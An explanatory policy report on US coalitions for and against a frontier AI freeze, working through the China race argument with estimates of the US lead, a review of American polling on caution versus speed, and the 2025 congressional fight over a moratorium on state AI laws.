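# US coalitions for and against a frontier AI freeze, and the argument about China

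## What a frontier AI freeze is and how China enters the argument

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training stronger ones. A freeze would halt that work for a set period or indefinitely, though companies could still sell their existing models. The idea drew wide attention in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause, and polls since then have found that most Americans favor caution. The usual objection in Washington is that if American companies stop, Chinese companies will take the lead, and that this would be worse than the risks of continuing.

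The camps in this dispute do not follow party lines. The frontier labs, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the strongest American models, and in 2026 their leaders began to ask for slower progress, though not a halt. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, lobbies for permission to sell more of them to China. AI investors spend heavily on elections, mostly to keep regulation light. Hawks treat AI chiefly as a contest of national power with China and press for export controls, the US rules that limit foreign sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Safety advocates fear that people will lose control of AI systems, and some want a treaty to stop development. The White House under President Donald Trump has made winning an AI race with China a declared aim. Several states, including California and New York, have passed AI safety laws.

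Congress could pass a law that freezes frontier AI development or one that bars states from regulating AI, but either would be hard to get through the Senate. Although a bill needs only a simple majority to pass, opponents can prolong the debate, and ending it normally takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Neither party has 60 seats, so a contested AI bill needs support from both. The main exception is reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a majority but is limited to provisions on spending and revenue.

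### Four proposals that people confuse

A unilateral freeze would bind only developers in the United States. A mutual freeze would bind developers in the United States and China, on terms that both governments accept and can verify. Most people who campaign for a halt want a mutual one. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats Pause AI as the most extreme of these campaigners, and quotes the group to show that even it asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would have to sign.

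Opponents often reply as if the proposal were unilateral. The Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes this habit in a dialogue where the supporter keeps explaining that the pause is mutual and the opponent keeps asking what China will do "while we unilaterally pause". The dialogue is a caricature, but the distinction matters because the standard objection about China applies in full only to a unilateral freeze.

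A mutual freeze has its own difficulties. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who asked what measure would show that a US-China pause had achieved its purpose, who would decide, and what would happen if the two governments disagreed. He also asked whether Washington would have to stop American investors from funding chip factories and AI labs in third countries, or revoke the passports of researchers who might move there.

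Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI improves without stopping training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes that distinction explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the source of the term's best-known definition. He wants companies to take enough time to align their models (make them reliably do what people intend) and safeguard them, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

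The word "moratorium" causes a different confusion, because in Congress since 2025 it has often meant a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Such a ban is a form of preemption, the power of federal law to block states from regulating. It restrains regulators and gives developers more freedom, but a voter who hears that a senator supports an "AI moratorium" could easily think the senator wants to restrict developers.

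### The race argument, premise by premise

Politicians usually state the race argument in a sentence. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would not.
2. The American lead is short enough to lose during the stop.
3. Losing the lead would be grave.
4. The danger of continuing to develop AI is smaller than the danger of losing the lead.
5. Therefore the United States should not stop.

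The conclusion needs all four premises, and the opponents of the argument do not all reject the same one.

Campaigners for a mutual freeze dispute the premise that China would not stop. They argue that Beijing's choice depends on what Washington offers, and they do not expect it to follow an American freeze out of goodwill. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, saw signs of an opening before the US-China talks of September 2026. It urged the American side to discuss the speed of AI development there, but warned against expecting a treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic. It considers China extremely unlikely to accept real constraints on its ability to close the gap so long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking the terms. This disagreement is about a negotiated halt. The premise remains a strong argument against a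 unilateral freeze, since neither side expects China to stop in return for nothing.

Defenders of safety regulation deny that the US lead over China is short. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which amounts to a lead of one to two years. Safety rules of the kind then under discussion might add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, so an American company able to train a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large. This is a good answer to anyone who calls testing requirements a gift to Beijing, but it does not support a unilateral freeze, which would stop all new training rather than 2% of it.

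On whether a Chinese lead would be grave, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives one of the fuller affirmative cases. Authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and powerful AI could remove that limit. An army could field a new capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Anthropic also offers a concrete case, its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together without human help. Had a Chinese lab reached that level before an American one, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. (Anthropic, it should be said, competes with the Chinese labs that it wants Washington to restrain.)

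Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this premise "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he questions what the lead consists of. One country may have the best model while the other has more of the robots, factories and trained engineers needed to build drones. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the state will control it. Bauschard is right that the claim that a better model leads to military domination needs an argument. The Mythos example provides part of one because it identifies a specific capability and what its owner could do with it, but it covers only cyberattack, which is one part of national power.

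Safety advocates mostly dispute the last premise, the comparison of dangers. Many of them expect superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, and think nobody yet knows how to control it. If they are right, it matters little which country builds it first. Amodei takes a middle position. He accepts that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but he also thinks the present speed is too dangerous. He therefore concludes, as Bauschard reports it, that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei said that with a two-year lead, American companies could perhaps spend six months of it on safety. He added that the plan might prove futile.

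The listed premises are also less independent than they look. Anthropic argues that a close race would make AI more dangerous, because companies would release models faster and governments would hesitate to regulate. Hawks can use this argument to defend the US lead on safety grounds, while safety advocates can use it to argue for ending the race by agreement.

Little of this reasoning appears in congressional debate. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* describes how members of Congress use the race to argue for different policies. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, invoked it to support more coal power, and Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, to support tighter limits on chip sales to China. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan used it to argue that companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape". Representative Blake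 Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that talk of the race had become commonplace and asked what strategies were behind it. Accepting that there is a race does not settle which policy would win it, or at what risk.

### What a freeze would do to the lead

The lead here means how many months the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

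Suppose that American developers stop and Chinese developers keep their pace. Each month of the freeze then takes one month off the lead:

lead after the freeze = lead at the start − length of the freeze

If the United States leads China by seven months, a three-month unilateral freeze would leave it four months ahead, a seven-month freeze would erase the lead, and a twelve-month freeze would put it five months behind. On that estimate, the race argument is weak against a short unilateral freeze but strong against a long one.

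Later measurements vary around that estimate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because the office chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones that developers cannot tune a model to pass. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that Chinese model, from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

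Shorter estimates of China's lag came with the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that Chinese models might now be only two or three months behind, rather than the six to nine people used to cite. *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), also reported that an unnamed Anthropic executive had claimed a lead of six to twelve months that same week. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot's next model matched the level of an American one within 93 days, though it remained 11 or 12 points below the leaders on a separate index.

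A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A shorter lag also doesn't always mean a smaller gap in ability, because the leader may be improving faster. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, a gap in capability about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That comparison is between open and closed models, not between countries, although many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Taken together, the evidence suggests an American lead of three to eight months, with the best-documented tests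 nearer the top of that range. If the lead is three months, even a three-month unilateral freeze would use up all of it.

### If China copies

The subtraction assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace without new American models to learn from. American companies accuse them of distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and training their own on the answers. Yusuf Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that recent attacks of this kind on Anthropic had produced more than 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that a single Chinese developer, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million of them. Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and he wanted Congress to act against the copying. But the same facts can also support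 the case for a slowdown. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter essay, infers that if Chinese progress follows American progress, a slowdown in the United States alone might slow both countries and preserve the lead without a treaty.

Let *s* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models. During a freeze, China progresses at 1 − *s* times its usual pace, so the American lead shrinks by (1 − *s*) times the length of the freeze. If *s* is one half, a three-month freeze shortens the lead by a month and a half, and a twelve-month freeze shortens it by six months, from seven to one. The United States stays ahead after a twelve-month freeze only if *s* is above five twelfths, or about 42%.

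Nobody knows what *s* is. Mahmood argues that independent innovation would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models a steady few months behind, but he concedes that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate. The gap has not been very steady, ranging from four months to fourteen, and a constant shortage of chips could also keep a country fairly consistently behind. mtslive calls the whole idea speculation and notes that Chinese labs have pioneered techniques that American labs now use.

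Another problem with the hopeful version is that a freeze would not withdraw the American models already on the market. A Chinese lab seven months behind could keep learning from them until it caught up, and only then would it run out of things to copy. In that case, relying on copying would keep the lab from overtaking the American labs but would not slow it in catching up.

| Lead at the start | China during the US freeze | After 3 months | After 12 months |
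|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Keeps its pace | US 4 months ahead | US 5 months behind |
| 7 months | Moves at half its pace | US 5.5 months ahead | US 1 month ahead |
| 7 months | Keeps its pace until level, then stalls | US 4 months ahead | Level |
| 3 months | Keeps its pace | Level | US 9 months behind |
| 3 months | Moves at half its pace | US 1.5 months ahead | US 3 months behind |

The table covers only the period up to the end of the freeze. American companies would restart with far more computing power than their Chinese rivals, so a five-month deficit might not be permanent. Whether it would last long enough to matter again depends on how serious a temporary Chinese lead would be.

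### Why a mutual freeze is a hard sale in Beijing

If neither country trains a stronger model for a year, a seven-month American lead is still seven months at the end of it. Supporters of a mutual freeze can therefore argue that hawks who want above all to keep China behind should welcome an agreement that holds it there. Amodei similarly thinks pacing could allow time for safety work without giving up the American lead, provided that developers coordinate.

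The reply works only if each country stops at its current level. If a treaty instead set a common ceiling at the level of the best existing model, Chinese labs could keep advancing until they reached it. At their usual pace, they would eliminate the US lead in seven months.

A freeze at current levels would leave China in second place. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a country whose technology is ahead of theirs. Officials remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the 19th century and are wary of any deal that could keep China in a lower rank. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue argues instead that China might agree to a freeze because it is behind. Both can be right, since a freeze would keep China from falling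 further behind but also from catching up. Which matters more to Beijing depends on whether it expects the gap to grow or shrink. Chinese leaders had less reason to stop if they believed the shorter 2026 estimates of the gap.

Anthropic concludes that the United States should first widen its lead over China to 12 or even 24 months, then negotiate from that position. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly treats China's hope of catching up as the obstacle to an agreement. But a wide lead could frighten Beijing into hostile action instead. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. The other way to win Chinese consent is to offer terms that let China catch up, such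 as the common ceiling, but those terms give up the lead that was supposed to make a mutual freeze attractive to hawks.

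## What Americans say when asked to weigh caution against beating China

Pollsters have asked Americans about the AI race with China in many ways since 2024, and majorities have usually chosen caution over speed, though the size of the majority depends on the question. About four in five people want safety rules for AI even if the rules slow it down, but when pollsters offer both a halt and a milder option, only a fifth to a third choose the halt. Most people, including many who want safety rules, also want the United States to have the most advanced AI.

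### The pace of AI

The simplest polls leave China out and ask whether AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought so in late September 2026, while 8% said it was developing too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said "too fast". The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 people from a probability panel, whose members NORC picks at random instead of accepting volunteers.

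Other pollsters got somewhat different figures. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that a September poll of 1,502 registered voters put it at half. That poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress in New York had made him a leading target of the AI industry. Its figure was the lowest of the three, though a group like his would presumably have welcomed a high one.

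### The wish to lead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), the most recent large survey on American leadership in AI, polled 3,488 adults in late June. Of these, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

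RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. The 72% is well above the share in Pew's top group, but much of that gap comes from the scales, since adding Pew's "somewhat important" group brings its total to 77%. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report 79% for a similar question that Gallup asked in 2025. So roughly three-quarters of Americans think the lead matters to some degree, and perhaps two-fifths feel strongly about it.

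RAND went further and concluded that the public appeared to agree with the White House that winning the race should be a top national priority. Its questions don't support a conclusion that strong, because RAND asked how important leadership was and how worrying a Chinese lead would be without asking people to weigh either against another concern. The AP-NORC poll asked people to rate several aims for government AI policy. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they could have called all of them very important, but competition with China still scored lowest.

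The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a similar ranking of reasons to build AI that performs as well as human experts. Of those surveyed, 83% called curing diseases a good reason, and 60% said the same of competing with other countries.

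Many Americans also think the United States is not ahead of China in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. Technical comparisons instead show an American lead of several months. A 2025 Gallup survey found that only 15% were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025).

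These beliefs don't seem very firm, though. The British firm Public First found almost the opposite in a poll reported by Futurism, in which 51% of American respondents thought the United States was leading, 24% thought China was, and 25% did not know. Pew let people answer that the countries were level, which Public First apparently did not, but this cannot explain the difference, because an extra option should reduce the share choosing China, and Pew's share was higher. The difference must come from the samples or the exact wording, and many respondents were probably guessing.

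Poll results by party give little sign that people who believe China is ahead want to speed up to catch it. In Pew's survey, 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans said China was ahead, and Democrats were less likely to care whether the United States led. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast in the AP-NORC poll.

### Trade-off questions

A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two goals, such as safety rules and staying ahead of China. It tests the race argument better than a question about either goal alone, as long as the wording gives the cautious answer a real downside.

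Gallup ran its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works to keep the United States ahead of China in technology. Vigers and Lall describe the choice as one between having the government maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing the rules. 80% of adults chose maintaining the rules, 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

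Of the same public, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% (80 + 79 − 100) must hold both views. The two views are compatible, because Gallup told respondents that rules might slow AI development, not that they would put China ahead, and a country that is ahead can slow down a little and stay ahead. The word "maintain" may also have raised support for caution, because people are often more willing to keep rules than to add them. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind.

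Other questions that mention slower progress produced majorities of quite different sizes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% against. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans*, a press release from a progressive advocacy group, put support for more government oversight, even if it slowed progress, at only 57%. All three polls mentioned much the same drawback but asked about different policies. "Independent safety standards" sound neutral, while "government oversight" puts off people who distrust the government, whatever they think of AI.

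None of those questions mentioned China, but a Fox News poll did in December 2025. It asked 1,001 registered voters whether they favored careful development to manage potential risks to the United States or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development. Seven months earlier, the Axios Harris poll had offered a similar choice without mentioning a rival country. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, and 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. If mentioning China turned many people against caution, Fox should have found less support for it than Axios Harris did, but it found slightly more. The comparison is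 rough, since Fox surveyed only registered voters and presented careful development as a way to protect the United States. Fox also did not tell respondents that careful development would let China win.

The polling firm Change Research came closer to doing so in April 2026, when it asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that could mean ceding the American lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still preferred the rules, and that more Republicans were for them than against. This is the most relevant of the trade-off results because the question named the downside that opponents of regulation warn about. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive globally. In that survey, most voters also supported keeping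 the American lead and slowing China's AI development.

| Poll | Respondents | Cost attached to caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 (Axios) | Americans | Later breakthroughs | 77% caution, 23% speed |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | US adults | Slower development | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Bullfinch Group, September 2025 (Demand Progress) | 1,700 registered voters | Slower progress | 57% for more oversight |
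| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | 1,001 registered voters | Forgoing speed meant to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% caution, 20% speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters | Possible loss of the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | US adults | Slower development | 86% for standards, 9% against |

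Some poll questions hardly require Americans to choose between caution and beating China. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path for AI, polled 1,040 Americans, and TIME reported the results. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries who could use them against the United States, which a hawk could easily support. In the same poll, 50% favored using America's advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23% wanted to outpace China as fast as possible. That cautious option also assumed that the United States would stay ahead.

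### When respondents first hear about the Chinese threat

A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, founded by former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, comes closest to testing how far China changes people's minds, because it asked the same people one question twice. Separate polls can't be compared for this purpose because their samples, dates and answer options differ. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for allowing rapid development rose to 33%. This cut the cautious side's lead from 47 points to 17.

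This effect is much larger than any visible in the comparison between Fox News and Axios Harris, most likely because Fox mentioned China only as part of one answer, while the Gingrich poll made people think about a Chinese lead before they answered again. A campaign focused almost entirely on that prospect might have a similar effect. Even so, the race argument persuaded only about one respondent in seven. Half of the public still wanted limits on American AI, and the sponsor had no reason to exaggerate that share, since it had warned that such limits could let China take the lead.

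A before-and-after question is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, in which the pollster would tell a randomly chosen half of the sample about China and ask everyone the question once. Apart from chance, the halves would differ only in whether they heard the message, so a difference in their answers would measure its effect. The Gingrich poll had no such comparison group. Its respondents could guess what interested the pollster, and some may have switched because a repeated question seems to invite a new answer, which would exaggerate the effect of the message. Others may have kept their first answer to look consistent, which would hide part of the effect, so the true figure could be above or below 14 points.

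The respondents also heard only one side. In a real debate someone would reply, perhaps by arguing that safety testing reduces American companies' lead very little. An experiment meant to imitate politics would include a group that heard both the warning and the reply.

### Rules, a slowdown or a halt

Most of the majorities described so far favor rules. A freeze is a much bigger step, and support for one varies greatly with the other options respondents are given.

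Large majorities of Americans support a pause when asked a yes-or-no question. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. A year earlier, in the survey for the Future of Life Institute, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Nearly three-quarters in the same survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many respondents must have approved of both policies, even though they differ.

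The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, who compared three policies in pairs: mandatory safety and security standards, no regulation, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. They preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

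At most 21% of voters, then, preferred the ban to both of the other policies. The remaining 42 points of its 63% came from people who chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. The institute interprets support for a ban as mainly a refusal to leave AI unregulated, and the numbers support that interpretation. The result also suits the institute, which favors standards, but the Quinnipiac University Poll, which has no such program, found a similar order of preference. In September 2026 it gave adults four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Slowing down drew 47%, and stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated drew 30%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it.

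| Poll | Alternatives to a halt | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | None: support or oppose | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 (Bryson Gillette) | None: each approach rated separately | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slowing down, and two further options | 30% |
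| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards | 21% |

Three in ten adults support a freeze, which is a large constituency for a policy that Washington treats as marginal. Together with those who chose a slowdown, they make up the 77% of adults who want American companies to at least slow down. Overall, though, the public mood is closer to support for a slower pace than for a freeze.

Superintelligence seems to worry people more than AI in general. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters from the end of September 2026. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It found that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm's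 2025 survey offered more choices, and 30% of adults said superhuman AI should never be developed, while a larger group could accept it on conditions. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, 82% agreed. Supporters of a permanent ban and people who only expect ordinary safety testing can both agree with that statement.

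The reported questions about a halt also don't specify whether China would stop. Quinnipiac's options concerned companies in the United States, which would make the halt unilateral, but respondents may not have noticed. The alternative is an international agreement, but in the Gingrich poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with one limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that registered voters were also split on cooperation in general. In a Fox News poll that May, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently, with six in ten Democrats on one side and six in ten Republicans on the other. Cooperation with friendly countries was more popular. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 42% wanted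 to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies, and 14% alone.

Freeze campaigners who cite the 68% therefore can't tell how many of those respondents would support a freeze without China. Some may have assumed that China would join, and might withdraw their support if told that it would not. Others may want American companies to stop in any case. To estimate the size of each group, a poll would have to describe a unilateral freeze to one random half of its sample and a mutual freeze to the other.

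### Sponsors and wording

Advocacy groups paid for many of these polls and chose the questions. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens, commissioned a survey that found guardrails and copyright protection more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes the result as a disconnect between voters and people in power. That may be right, but a coalition of artists had an obvious reason to compare support for copyright protection with support for beating China.

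The order of questions can also help a sponsor. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) lists a question about whether AI could soon be used dangerously, for instance to develop nuclear or biological weapons or to blackmail users. The next question is whether companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. If respondents got the questions in that order, they answered the second just after thinking about weapons of mass destruction. According to the group's press release, 79% of voters wanted proof of safety.

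But sponsorship doesn't explain the overall pattern. Fox News, Gingrich's project and a think tank devoted to American competitiveness all found that more people favored caution than speed, and Demand Progress, which campaigns for regulation, reported a smaller majority for oversight than Gallup found for rules. The alternatives a poll offers have more influence. The AI Policy Institute tested this by pairing the same ban on local data centers with two different alternatives. The ban got 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but it got 38% and lost when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety and other requirements.

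Forced-choice questions also lead people who have no opinion to pick a side. In Fox's May 2026 poll, respondents split 80% to 19% on whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, which leaves almost nobody undecided, although a third of Pew's respondents could not say which country was ahead. With rating questions, some people approve of whatever they hear. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 52% of people working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents endorsed both.

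The AI Policy Institute drew its sample from online panels that people choose to join, then weighted it by age, education, 2024 vote and other characteristics to match the population. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as a greater interest in technology among people who answer surveys online. The AP-NORC figures are more trustworthy because they come from a randomly selected panel. But sampling bias would have to be very large to reverse a result like 78% to 8%.

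### How much AI counts in people's votes

A large majority can have little political force if few of its members vote on the issue. For example, *The Argument*, a magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026 (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who considered extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, did not list AI among their top issues.

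These people may not mean what they say about extinction, may see nothing a candidate could do about it, or may be more troubled by problems they face every month, such as prices. A survey of priorities can't distinguish between these explanations. Gold reports that in September, after prominent researchers had publicly warned of catastrophe, the poll for Bores's organization still found AI last among 13 issues that voters cared about.

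The answers look different when AI is the only subject. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. The Human Artistry Campaign called its own subject "a vote-moving issue". Unlike a question about urgency, though, a ranking makes respondents weigh AI against other issues, which is closer to what happens in an election. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 74% of voters said AI would become a more important political issue.

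Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle it better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. President Trump's handling of AI had 31% approval and 67% disapproval. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier NBC News poll, of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, also found that voters trusted neither party on AI, and that 57% thought its costs outweighed its benefits. Voters who want AI to slow down therefore have no obvious party to choose, and politicians who ignore them have less to fear than polls on the pace of AI would suggest.

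Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The public prefers government to industry as the regulator of AI, but does not agree on which part of government should do it. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should regulate AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, and about one in ten wanted no regulation. When the AI Policy Institute offered only two options, 62% chose government-led safety standards and 24% chose company-led ones.

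Few voters want to bar states from regulating AI. In the institute's June 2026 survey, 16% chose that option, and even among Republicans only 20% did. Another 50% would let states regulate until Congress passed a federal law, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 14% were unsure. The institute adds the 50% and the 20% to conclude that 70% want states to keep some authority. But one could also add the 50% to the 16%, which gives 66% who might accept federal rules in place of state ones, provided that Congress wrote the federal rules first.

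## The fight over state AI laws, 2025–2026

The race argument had its first large test in Congress in 2025, in a debate over state AI laws. Republican leaders wanted to stop states from enforcing these laws for ten years, arguing that they would help China overtake the United States. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. President Trump then pursued the same aim by executive order, and in 2026 two House members proposed pairing limits on the states with safety duties for the largest AI companies. None of these measures would have imposed a general halt on training AI models.

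### The ten-year bar in the budget bill

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget package Republicans planned to pass through reconciliation. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, had argued that the United States must "make sure that we win the battle against China", and that regulating as Europe or California does would make the country uncompetitive. The House passed the package on May 22 by a single vote.

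Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for a pause on state AI laws before a House subcommittee. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months, he said, and a founder in a dorm room or garage might face hundreds of different definitions and compliance rules. Congress had used similar pauses before, as in 1998, when it stopped states and cities from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet access. Thierer thought existing laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products could deal with harm from AI while American companies invested to compete with China.

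In the Senate, the moratorium became a condition on federal money, because reconciliation covers only spending and revenue. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the effort. His revised text offered states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, according to the committee's fact sheet, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. Only states that accepted the money would have to stop enforcing, for ten years, specified restrictions on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The committee warned that America was at serious risk of ceding its dominance in AI to China unless Congress acted soon. It also objected to letting a single state set the rules for the whole country.

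The offer was poorly suited to that purpose. Split evenly, the fund came to about $10 million per state, and California, where the leading labs are based, could have refused its share and kept regulating. (Democrats disputed that states could escape the condition so easily.)

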